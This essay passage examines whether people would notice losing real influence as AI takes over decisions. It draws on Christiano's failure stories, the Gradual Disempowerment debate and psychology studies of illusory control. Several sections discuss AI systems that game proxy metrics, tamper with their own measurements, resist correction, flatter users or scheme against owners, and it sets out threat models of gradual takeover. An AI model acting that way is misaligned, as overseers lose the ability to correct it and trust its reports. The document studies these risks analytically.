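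Shulman's argument works best if people know that something needs undoing, and the investor in the first story doesn't know this. In the bus example, the company reaches the second stage only because someone decides to audit a report that looks excellent. The frightened people in the 2021 story would have strong reason to use their AI as Shulman suggests. Christiano avoids Shulman's objection in that story by assuming that a lot of alignment work, much of it done with AI assistants, has failed. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would be this difficult, but he did not argue for that view there.

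The two men disagreed less about how long the middle state would last. Christiano accepted that it might look brief to an onlooker and that a robot takeover might follow within about a year. For the 2021 story, he guessed that 3 to 30 years might separate a fairly strange world from one changing too fast for anyone to follow. He set the story near the short end of that range, though even three years would give a board time to approve a dozen quarterly reports.

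### What would stop people changing course

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke noted that the 2019 essay hardly explains why people couldn't fix the problem once they saw it. He gave five reasons: competition makes it hard to stop using the systems, people who profit from them lobby against regulation, informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, society comes to depend on the systems, and the systems resist correction.

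Disagreement about whether all is well matters most for what people believe. Those who think all is well can cite every official figure, because the systems optimise those figures, while their opponents may have only a feeling that life could be better.

Even people who knew the truth might not act on it. Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid and try to find fault with the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. Dependence on AI could go further, because a society whose doctors and lawyers were AI systems would probably close its medical and law schools, and then no human would know how to take over their work.

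The systems could resist without plotting. One of Clarke's examples is a police AI tasked with minimising the number of complaints by the end of each day. It might give better protection to people who don't complain, which would reduce complaints and give the police minister a good figure to announce. It would have no reason to run a publicity campaign to persuade citizens that complaining is pointless, because the benefit would come too late to count.

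Clarke also looked at a precedent, CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Relying on a podcast, he reports that in one year New York's recorded crime was down by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. The figures were badly distorted, but the city did become safer. People also discovered the distortion, and Clarke worries that they would find it harder to catch an AI system interfering with its own measurements.

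Shah disagreed in part, because researchers can examine the inside of an AI model far more easily than a human brain. He thought replacing officers one at a time shouldn't make a police department much more opaque, though replacing the whole department with a single system probably would. But the evidence about New York came from officers willing to talk about what their colleagues did. An AI-run department would have few such witnesses, and the same scores might have taught its AI systems what to say in an interview.

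The colonisation of New Zealand is Clarke's closest historical parallel. Trade with the British made the Māori richer at first, and each tribe had good reason to take part, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Each chief made a real decision, and the early results were good. When the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, the Māori learned how much control they had lost. Officials in Part I of Christiano's essay might never get such clear evidence that they had lost control.

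### Dantzig's vinegar

Late in 2019, a critic on LessWrong asked why people wouldn't simply notice that their proxies had gone wrong. The critic thought people usually try a new method on everything and drop it where it gives silly answers. George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented a fast method for solving planning problems in the 1940s, did this when he used it to plan his own diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever menu the computer produced, and the first one included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate sensibly.

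One reply was that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, so he could find its mistakes without suffering from them, whereas an AI system that acts by itself may do harm before anyone looks. Dantzig could also see the vinegar on the menu and reject the plan. The people in Christiano's 2021 story have stopped reading plans, so they would know only what the system reported about the results.

The critic also saw no sign of the failure in 2019, when machine learning was already widely used. The critic asked why Christiano had singled out its weakness at hard-to-measure goals, when it was also weak at, for instance, learning causes and working with little data. Another reply was that the story applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and that the other weaknesses will probably fade as the technology improves. Christiano, answering a similar doubt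 under the 2019 essay, agreed that AI doesn't have to be weak at hard-to-measure goals. He expected that weakness from the current methods, which try many things and do more of whatever works.

The lack of evidence is a weaker objection now than it was in 2019. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their developers' specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Both could be right, because Redwood's complaint is mainly about work that is hard to measure.

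## The gradual disempowerment argument: human office without human influence

In Christiano's stories, people lose control because training rewards AI systems for results that look good. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if AI systems did roughly what their developers wanted. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a coordinated seizure of power.

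Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people's interests because they depend on people, and not only because of elections and laws. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff offices, companies need them as workers and customers, and an institution that treats people too badly loses some of that support. The researchers think competition will end this dependence once machines do nearly every job better or more cheaply.

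Suppose a state raises 70% of its tax revenue from people's work, and a tenth of the workforce strikes against a new law. The strike costs the state 7% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and people's work brings in only 5%, the same strike costs 0.5%. The constitution hasn't changed and everyone can still vote, but the government has lost most of its financial reason to listen to people between elections.

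Aghion and Tirole's model takes α, the measure of how well the agent's choices suit the principal, as given. *Gradual Disempowerment* in effect offers a theory of what determines α when the principal is a whole population and the agent is a government or an economy. On this theory, α is high because the government or economy needs the population, and it will fall as that need declines.

The paper's passage on the state gives a reason to doubt that elected politicians could change how the state behaves, which they would need to do for votes to still protect people. Politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Suppose a transport minister orders every city to keep an adequate bus service in its poor districts. One AI system drafts the law, another specifies what "adequate" requires of the bus company,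 and a third reports to the minister on whether the company has complied. The minister chose to have the law and nobody disobeyed her, but the number of buses depends on how the systems interpret "adequate".

Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) describes how people usually answer the argument. If AI takes away people's wages, they say, the state will redistribute the money. If the state stops caring about people, democratic institutions and culture will hold it to account. If culture drifts, there may be an economic or political solution. These three safeguards all depend on institutions needing people, so they could fail together, even though each answer is reasonable on its own. If each safeguard had a one in ten chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a thousand if they were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed from the same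 cause. Having three safeguards is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, though this doesn't show that they will fail.

### Losing influence and failing to notice

People could lose their influence and know it. In its summary, *Gradual Disempowerment* says humans would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, but the reasons it gives mostly concern why it would be hard to stop. It argues that companies that gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which will make it harder for either to protect people, and this could happen even if people noticed it.

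"Gradual Disempowerment" also warns that prosperity may hide a shift in power from people, as good results hid one from Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. Anyone who looked into how decisions were made could still discover the shift.

Relying on AI to interpret the law would also make the change harder to see, because a minister who can't read her own laws can't tell whether their meaning has shifted. But her political opponents would have a motive to find out, and probably their own AI systems to help.

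The paper's argument about culture is more direct. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, they will shape what people believe, including what they believe about who is in charge. Tom Davidson, a researcher who finds much of the paper unconvincing, answers in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that people will still have the money, so their preferences will still constrain what AI systems produce. Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Another participant thought that volume might not matter much, because even if groups that want people to keep power paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems writing content, those systems might produce material as engaging as everyone else's, and people might prefer it. This is plausible where people choose what they read, but less so where a single company's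 system chooses for them.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, expects people to hear about the biases of AI systems and sometimes notice them, but he thinks AI will remain the most trustworthy source for almost everybody. He compares it to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political topics but still the best source for most readers. Someone can know that a source is biased without knowing which of its statements to reject. A minister could accept that her AI advisers are biased and still have no better account of whether last year's law worked.

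Duvenaud and Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper, also compare future officeholders to kings. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud asked how kings, who at first owned everything and had absolute power, became figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre". Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king around the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say over the taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over them or how the money is spent.

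The British monarchy shows that an office can outlast its influence by centuries, but it is poor evidence that the loss goes unnoticed. As one critic pointed out, Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to those who resisted. The kings knew what they were losing. If anyone was mistaken about who held power, it was the public Bagehot described, which revered the monarchy while others governed.

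### Falling behind with open eyes

Much of the debate about the paper concerns competition. One commenter imagined that a company could hire either one human worker or five AI workers for $5,000 a month. With $10,000 a month, one company employs a person and five AI workers while its rival employs ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the rival unless the person contributes as much as five AI workers.

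A defender of the paper applied the same reasoning to control. In the defender's example, two groups of people and AI compete. The people in the first group tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in the second ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first group would win and that its people would no longer be in power.

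A critic replied that the condition need not put the second group at much of a disadvantage. An AI that faithfully served the group could compete just as hard and let its people decide later how to use what it gained. If nobody had yet built an AI that faithful, the group would take a large, one-time loss by stopping to build one. The critic imagined a race with a single winner, in which the second group starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If the group spends a month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which gives it a 1/3 chance. If the safety work has an even chance of succeeding, the group both wins and keeps control of its AI in 1/6 of cases, compared with 1/2 if it had not needed the delay.

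The two sides therefore disagree about whether keeping people in charge causes a single loss or a continuing one. In the table, both groups start at the same size, and the figures show the second group's share of their combined resources. In the middle column, the second group loses a tenth of its resources at the start. In the last column, it falls another 2 per cent behind the first group every month.

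| Years | Share after a single 10% loss | Share if it falls 2% behind each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 44% |
| 5 | 47% | 23% |
| 10 | 47% | 8% |
| 20 | 47% | 0.8% |

Even in the bottom right corner, the people in the second group still steer their own company, because their AI does what they ask and would do something else if they asked for that. But the company is now so small that their choices hardly affect the economy around it. They could correctly believe that they control the company but overestimate how much that control matters.

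They would probably discover their mistake soon, because a shrinking market share is easy to look up. The people in the first group gave up control on purpose. Competition is therefore a reason to expect people to lose influence, but little reason to expect them not to notice. In reply to a critic, one of the paper's co-authors accepted that people may enter the trap knowingly if coordination is hard.

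### Why owners and voters might find out

According to a reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger see gradual disempowerment as a problem but not an existential threat by itself. Critics in the paper's online discussion gave several reasons to think people would find out in time.

One critic expected people to keep owning the AI systems throughout the transition and to want honesty from them. Companies would sometimes lie and tamper with measurements, as they do now, but enough people would object that somebody would build an AI police force to catch the companies that did. Senators might not understand how the state's AI systems worked, but they would know what the systems had done and could replace them if the results were obviously bad. The critic guessed there was a 20 per cent chance that AI systems would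 scheme against their owners and, even without scheming, a 10 per cent chance that they would lie egregiously despite some effort to prevent it.

Another critic expected people to train AI systems to give advice and ask them where each way of organising a government or company would lead. If the answer was that everyone would lose power, people would choose something else. The critic also doubted that directors would hand their company to a system that served the company's mission statement instead of them, because people with power rarely give it away. Shareholders and voters could remove leaders who did, and the rest of society could take to court any organisations that still went astray.

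Davidson makes a similar argument about the people at the top. He can't see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if alignment were solved, since they could have truthful superintelligent assistants to warn them. He expects the process to concentrate power in a few people instead of taking it from everyone. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

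This objection matters a great deal for humanity's survival, but less for what most officials believe about their own influence. A junior minister whose decisions no longer affect anything is in the same position whether the influence went to an AI system or to a billionaire who controls one, and she may find it equally hard to notice that she has lost it.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that insisting on human decisions might come to look like letting a ten-year-old make big ones. He argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control. He has a point under the definition of steering used here, because the bus director could delegate every decision and still steer through her preferences alone. But she couldn't tell from good results whether she was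 steering or just lucky.

Davidson also argues that because the danger is gradual, people can deal with problems as they emerge. Most of the work can wait, he says, until they understand the problems better and have powerful AI to help. This argument assumes that people would notice the problems emerging. To support that assumption, Davidson relies mainly on truthful AI.

### Honest advisers and whom they serve

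An adviser can help only if somebody asks it the right question. One commenter recalled that early in the pandemic, American officials had made it illegal to test people for COVID-19. An honest AI would have told them this was a mistake, but the commenter doubted anyone would have asked. Junior officials would have asked for the standard procedure, and senior ones for the decision least likely to embarrass them. Similarly, the bus director asks which timetable will reduce late arrivals. To learn whether she is steering the outcome, she would have to ask what would have happened if she had chosen another option, and it would be odd to ask that when she has just got the result she wanted.

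Some people may prefer not to ask whether humans still have influence. Kulveit reports that intelligent people who follow the argument often turn away from it towards more familiar AI risks, and he suspects that researchers at AI companies have an institutional interest in not engaging with it too deeply. He calls this account subjective and says he doesn't know what is really going on. It is weak evidence, because people also turn away from arguments they find vague, and vagueness is one of Davidson's complaints about the paper. But one reader of Kulveit's essay admitted feeling an impulse to dismiss such worries to justify continuing technical work, where the next steps were clearer. Green found something similar in governments, which benefit from not knowing whether human oversight works.

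If the director does ask, even an honest adviser will repeat the mistakes in the bus company's reports if it reads nothing else. It also needs independent evidence, such as passengers' complaints or a count of buses on the street.

The adviser may also be loyal to the organisation that built it rather than to the person asking. Kulveit argues that people's AI will not be a faithful personal representative running in their garage. The more capable a system is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or a government built it, and by the time it is built, weaker AI systems will already have changed what those organisations reward.

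In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit argued that if the American government's AI systems serve the state in general, no human will have real power over them and officials will only rubber-stamp their decisions. If the systems serve the president personally, he said, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't protect the people, as the state is formally supposed to do.

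Kulveit's dilemma leaves out an arrangement that already exists in many countries, where civil servants serve whichever government is in office, but only within the law. AI systems could do the same, and a minister could then direct them without owning them. But how much she could direct would depend on what the law allowed, and in the paper's scenario she would also have to ask AI systems what that was.

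Even if a well-informed adviser is honest with her, she may have no way to act on the advice. A reply defending the paper imagined an AI that politely confirms that its user is losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then says it can't advise on destabilising the government, because government-aligned overseers are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead. The joke is unfair to legal reforms, but climate policy is a serious example of the same difficulty. Scientists have described the consequences of warming in detail, and governments still haven't done enough to prevent them.

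Some people might hear the warning and decide not to act. A co-author suggested that leaders would accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over. As more leaders accepted such deals, the rest would find it harder to refuse, because they would need power in the short term to have any later. Leaders who took the deal would know that they had lost control of the future.

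### Who would sell an honest adviser?

Davidson then made the best case he could against his own view, and it explains better than the paper does how people might fail to notice. In this scenario, developers know how to make AI truthful but find that it sells badly, because customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. Truthful systems also make the companies look bad, so the companies stop offering them on certain subjects. They don't want to admit this even internally, and eventually their own owners and employees have no truthful AI to consult. Governments likewise want AI that justifies what they are already doing.

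Davidson imagines such systems becoming more reliable wherever people can check the answers, while playing down future dangers. A few people would still see what was happening, but everyone else would treat their warnings as attacks. Nobody would need to plan the deception, and the people running the companies would believe their own reassurances.

The leading developers' published rules currently tell AI models not to deceive people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone. It rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to mislead users by default, either by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.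 On a plain reading, that also covers white lies.

Both rules cover a false statement to a director about her own influence. A system would break both if it told her that her choice had reduced late arrivals when it knew that all three plans contained the same timetable. It is harder to say whether the rules cover silence, as when Asimov's Machine declined to explain the steel figures. The Machine told no lie, but it withheld information that would have changed Byerley's understanding.

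The rules can do less about an adviser that has no information about whether the director's choices matter. A system could follow the rules and never mention the director's influence, because nobody asked and because it had never worked out what would have happened under the other plans. One system might draft the options, another carry them out and a third write the report, and each could be honest about its own part without having information about whether the director's choice mattered. Models also don't always follow the rules their developers write for them.

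Davidson found his own scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still doesn't consider it a major threat. He argues that AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that this truthfulness might well carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers, and a company could keep a truthful model for internal use even if it sold a flattering one.

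Questions about a person's own influence would be a demanding test of whether truthfulness carries over, because the answers are hard to check. The director can count this month's late buses, but she has no way to know how many there would have been under the plan she rejected. If a system told her she had chosen well, she would have little reason to doubt it, and its developer would be unlikely to lose her as a customer.

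## Experiments on people whose choices made little or no difference

Unlike the bus director, psychologists running an experiment know whether a participant's choices affect the result, because they decide that beforehand. This lets them compare how much control participants have with how much participants think they have.

### How to measure control

The usual measure is ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(result | action) − P(result | no action).

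ΔP is the chance of a result when someone acts, minus the chance of the same result when she doesn't. The result is more common when she acts if ΔP is positive, and equally common either way if ΔP is zero.

Suppose the bus director has considered 100 proposals. She approved 90 of them, and 81 of those were followed by good results. She refused the other 10, the system did something else, and 9 of those cases turned out well too.

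| Decision | Good result | Bad result | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Refused | 9 | 1 | 90% |

ΔP is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so her record gives no evidence that her approval helped. But she has seen approval and success together 81 times and success without her approval only nine times, and those nine cases are the most important for her to remember.

Ten refusals are also very few to learn from. If one more of them had gone badly, ΔP would have been 0.1, and her approval would have looked useful. If directors' decisions made no difference and results were good 90 per cent of the time, about a quarter of directors would see at least two of their ten refusals go badly by chance. A director who never refuses can't calculate ΔP at all, because she has no results from refusals to subtract.

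ΔP can also be positive when she has no influence. If she refuses only proposals for the most congested routes, where any plan would do badly, good results will follow her approvals more often than her refusals, even if her decisions change nothing. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the results in advance or drawing them at random.

### Pressing a button that does nothing

In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and a green light. On each round, students chose whether to press the button and saw whether the light came on. At the end, they estimated how much control they had over the light. Students without symptoms of depression overestimated their control when the light came on often or when they wanted it to come on. Mildly depressed students judged their control accurately.

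In *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) ran a similar task with 49 psychology students in Spain. A flash appeared on a screen 50 times, and whenever it stopped, the students tried to bring it back by pressing the space bar. They were told that a return after one second meant success and one after five seconds meant failure. The computer had fixed the sequence beforehand, with 38 quick returns and 12 slow ones. Afterwards, the students rated how far the flashes had depended on what they did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 37.

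The correct answer was zero, the bottom of the scale, so a careless or uncertain student could only err upwards. That may account for some of the 37 points. But students who pressed more often also reported more control, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain. On average, students pressed on three-quarters of the rounds. Anyone who pressed every time saw 38 successes follow a press and never found out what would have happened without pressing.

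The researchers then gave another 198 people instructions meant to change how often they pressed. One group pressed on 48 per cent of rounds and rated their control at 26, while the other pressed on 65 per cent and rated it at 31. Blanco and colleagues conclude that how often people pressed affected their sense of control, but the gap between the averages, about 4.5 points, is roughly equal to its standard error, so this result alone could easily be due to chance.

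Further support comes from *Illusions of causality*, in which Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their group's work, much of it using the same kind of task with a medical story. People typically read the records of 40 or 50 invented patients, some of whom took a drug, and rate how well the drug works. When the drug does nothing, they rate it more highly if 75 per cent of patients recover than if 25 per cent do, and more highly if most patients take it. The effect of frequent use is especially strong when recovery is also frequent, because the two then coincide more often.

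The next table shows how often action and success would coincide in 100 cases if the action had no effect.

| How often the person acts | How often the result is good | Coincidences in 100 cases | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81 | 0 |
| 90% | 30% | 27 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 18 | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | 6 | 0 |

An official who approves nearly everything a competent AI system proposes belongs in the first row. If the laboratory findings carry over, this combination is the most likely to convince her that her approvals produce the results. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she also has good reason to check a competent agent less, so she could become more confident in her influence while knowing less about the decisions.

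The comparison isn't exact, because pressing a button is an action and leaving it alone is not, while approving and refusing a proposal are both actions, and refusing is probably the more memorable one. An official who remembers her ten refusals vividly might notice that nine of them turned out fine. None of these experiments used approvals, so they don't show whether she would remember her refusals or her approvals.

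### Mistaken, but not blind to evidence

People can often tell when they have control. According to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, their judgements respond to small changes in how much their actions affect the outcome (ΔP), and when they have no control and success is rare, they usually rate their control close to zero. An official would therefore have a better chance of discovering that her approvals do nothing if the AI system rarely succeeded than if it usually did.

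Even people's mistakes about control seem to have some basis in what they saw. In the experiments behind *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often claimed control they didn't have, but their claims tracked chance correlations between what they did and what happened next. Simulations showed that responding to such correlations was enough to produce the illusion, without any inflated view of one's own powers. The unlucky quarter of directors in the earlier example would be making this kind of mistake, since their records would show better results after approval.

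People may also report an effect too readily. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (2024) distinguishes the ability to detect a causal relation from the tendency to report one. In the research it reviews, when the outcome occurred often, people reported causal relations more readily but were no better or worse at detecting them. They also reported more causal relations when correctly reporting one earned more points than correctly reporting none. Politicians often face similar incentives, because a minister gets credit for a policy that worked but very little for saying that the improvement would have happened anyway.

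People can form such beliefs without a personal stake, though. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* cites people who formed them by asking someone else to throw dice for them, watching sport, or hearing that somebody felt better after taking a fake medicine. A board that watches a director approve one successful plan after another could therefore form the belief just as she does.

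The belief may also outlast the good results that produced it. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* describes two experiments, with about 70 and 100 people, in which a light bulb that came on more often gave people a stronger sense of control. People with a stronger sense of control kept going longer when the rewards later declined. An official who took office during several good years might similarly go on believing, for a while after results got worse, that her approvals made a difference.

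### Can asking the right question remove the illusion?

Alloy and Abramson's claim that depressed people see their lack of control more clearly has not held up well. Moore and Fresco's *Depressive realism* (2012) combined 75 studies of 7,305 people and found an overall effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. Amelia Dev and colleagues tested the claim in 2022 with 246 online workers and 134 students, who each completed 40 rounds of a task with a button and a light bulb. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* reports that depression made little difference among the students, while the more depressed online workers overestimated their control.

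Alloy disputed the result in an interview reported in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*. She pointed out that the new study had not found an illusion of control among the non-depressed people either, which made the comparison hard to interpret. She also noted that Dev's team had asked people throughout the task how likely the bulb was to light if they pressed, whereas the original team waited until the end.

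If that difference explains the missing illusion, it matters more for officials than anything about depression. An official who had to estimate every month how likely a good result was with and without her approval might never come to believe that her approval produced the good results. This is a guess, since Alloy listed several other differences between the studies and nobody in the exchange tested this one separately.

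Paying people to be accurate may be a less lasting remedy. In an experiment reported in Tang's *Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, paying non-depressed students for accuracy improved their judgements immediately afterwards, but they overestimated their control again on later tasks.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether some people in these studies were wrong. Msetfi and colleagues found the original difference between depressed and non-depressed students only when the light came on often and there were long pauses between rounds. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* explains that during the pauses students couldn't press and the light never came on, so each pause was a time with no action and no result. Suppose a student presses on 20 rounds and gets 15 lights, and doesn't press on another 20 and also gets 15. ΔP is zero. If she also counts 40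 pauses, the light has come on in only 15 of 60 cases without a press, or 25 per cent, and ΔP rises to 0.5.

An official could make the same calculation. If things improve in the weeks when she signs something and stay the same in the weeks when her system sends her nothing to sign, her signature will seem to cause the improvements. Her figures would be correct, but they wouldn't show that it did, because the system chose which weeks to send her something to sign.

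### Does choosing create the illusion?

Ellen Langer's 1975 lottery study, the most famous source of the idea, tested choice rather than repeated action. Some people picked their own lottery ticket and others were given one. The experimenter then offered to buy the tickets back. According to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024), people who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Psychologists took this to mean that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win.

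Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, expected to confirm that choice causes an illusion of control. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found no evidence that it does. They had fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance for nearly all the comparisons. Langer's tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so some people may have wanted more money for a ticket because they liked the player they had picked. Others may have expected to regret selling a ticket they had chosen if it won.

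In most of the new lotteries, people either chose a number or received one at random, and then rated their chances or bet on the number. Choosing made no difference to their ratings or bets, even when the researchers kept the odds vague. In one experiment, every number had a 35 per cent chance of winning, and people bet 18 cents of a 50-cent bonus whether they had chosen or not. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, so that choosing gave people some control, those who could choose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

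An apparent illusion did turn up when the researchers asked people to estimate the probability that their own box, out of two, three or four, held a prize. With three boxes, choosers said 35.6 per cent on average and the others 32.1. But this can happen without choice changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 give each box a one in three chance, while ten believe that the middle box has a 60 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each. If everyone chooses, those ten take the middle box, and the average estimate for people's own boxes is

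(90 × 33.3 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 36 per cent.

If the boxes are assigned at random, the average is 33.3 per cent, because most of the ten people get a box they think is bad. Letting people choose only matches them with the box they already believed in.

Klusowski and colleagues tested this by asking some people for estimates before anyone had a box. Between a quarter and a third of them already thought the boxes had unequal chances, although they had read that the chances were equal. Choosing didn't strengthen this belief. In one experiment, people gave their favourite box a 40 per cent chance on average before choosing and 38 per cent afterwards.

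Monson and colleagues repeated the test with 3,064 people. They found unequal beliefs in 22.0 per cent of those who had chosen a box, 22.2 per cent of those who had received one, and 20.7 per cent of those who didn't have one yet. People who believed in fate or astrology were much more likely to hold unequal beliefs.

So offering an official three options probably isn't enough to make her believe she has influence, at least if she knows the options are equivalent. People don't always want a choice that makes little difference, either. When Klusowski's team let 152 people either pick from identical-looking chocolates or have one picked at random, 69 per cent left it to chance.

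These findings are compatible with the button experiments, because the tasks differ. The lottery players made one choice and gave their answers before seeing any result, and most of them knew the rules. The button pressers saw dozens of results and had to work out the rules for themselves. The bus director is more like the button pressers, because she doesn't know that all three plans contain the same timetable change, and she keeps seeing good results after she approves one.

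### Small adjustments, useless settings and swapped photographs

People may value a little control over an algorithm even when they know how little it is. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of an imperfect statistical model. In one experiment, about half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and about seven in ten chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly. The model was nearly as popular when adjustments were limited to two percentile points as when they were limited to ten.

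People knew the limit and could move the forecast within it, so this was not an illusion of control. But it suggests that an organisation could make its managers much more willing to accept a system by giving them even very little power over it. If the bus director could move any departure by two minutes, she might accept a timetable she would otherwise have rejected, even though the system would still decide which districts got buses.

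In their 2018 study *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts people saw. Some of the settings worked and others acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

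It is hard to tell whether a news feed has improved, which probably helped the useless settings survive. A manager who asks an AI system to give more weight to fairness when it ranks projects has the same difficulty. She could compare rankings made with and without the instruction only if someone produced both.

Officials might also not notice when the system carries out something they didn't choose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People spotted only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.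 Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

The bus director's ability to explain why she chose a plan is therefore weaker evidence that she chose it than it seems. Memory of the moment of choosing isn't fully reliable either. *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* reports two studies in which people quickly picked one of several options before a computer highlighted one at random. If the highlight came soon enough, they reported having already picked that option more often than chance predicts. Both effects are more plausible when an official is giving her fortieth approval of a busy afternoon than when she has argued over a decision for weeks, especially if she has kept her notes.

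### Satisfied without feeling in control

Good results don't always make people feel in control of an AI system. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 4.22 out of five and their control at 3.33. About 78 per cent rated their satisfaction at four or more, but only 45 per cent rated their control that highly.

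If this pattern held for officials, many could be content with an AI system and still suspect that they weren't steering it. The survey is far from proof of this, because it relied on volunteers from technology forums, measured control with a single question, and couldn't check how much control anyone really had. The button experiments measured something different, because they asked people whether their actions had caused an event.

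More worryingly, people in the survey who checked the chatbot's answers more often felt no more in control (the correlation was 0.06), while people who felt comfortable telling it that it was wrong felt somewhat more in control (0.30). These correlations can't establish what produces the feeling. But a director who often edits her system's wording might feel more in control than one who compares its figures with another source, even though the second learns more about whether to approve.

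Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a Google DeepMind tool that shows users its assumptions about a request and lets them change those assumptions before it makes a picture, story or video. Eight people from their own institution used it for half an hour. On a scale where three meant no change, they rated their sense of agency at 4.09 and their sense of authorship at 2.75 on average. One person felt more agency than usual because there were more options. Another had picked from the tool's options at every step and by the end didn't know whether the result was what they had originally wanted. With eight people and no comparison group, the averages mean little, but people who govern by choosing from a shortlist could come to have the same doubt as the second person.

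People who are told at the start who is in control may also keep believing it after control switches. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 24 people interview virtual characters. Before each interview, an experimenter correctly told them whether a person or a computer was controlling the character. In half the interviews, control switched after the second of five questions. The researchers found no evidence that people changed their minds about who was in control, although they liked the characters more when a person controlled them for longer or towards the end.

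These people were judging somebody else's control, so their position was closer to a citizen's than a minister's. They also had little evidence to judge by, because the computer played recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the characters live, and the interviewers couldn't ask follow-up questions. Even when they later watched the recordings knowing that control might have switched, their first belief still shaped their judgements. A public that had correctly learned that people ran a ministry might be similarly slow to notice a handover to AI if the announcements kept the same style.

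### From the laboratory to an office

Most of these tasks took minutes and involved cents. An official has years to discover that her decisions don't matter, but the extra time helps only if she sometimes refuses to approve something or can see what happens where nobody approves. Higher stakes might make her more careful. Earlier research had found a stronger illusion with small stakes than with large ones, which is partly why Klusowski's team offered small bonuses. But an official with a career to protect also has more to lose by making that discovery.

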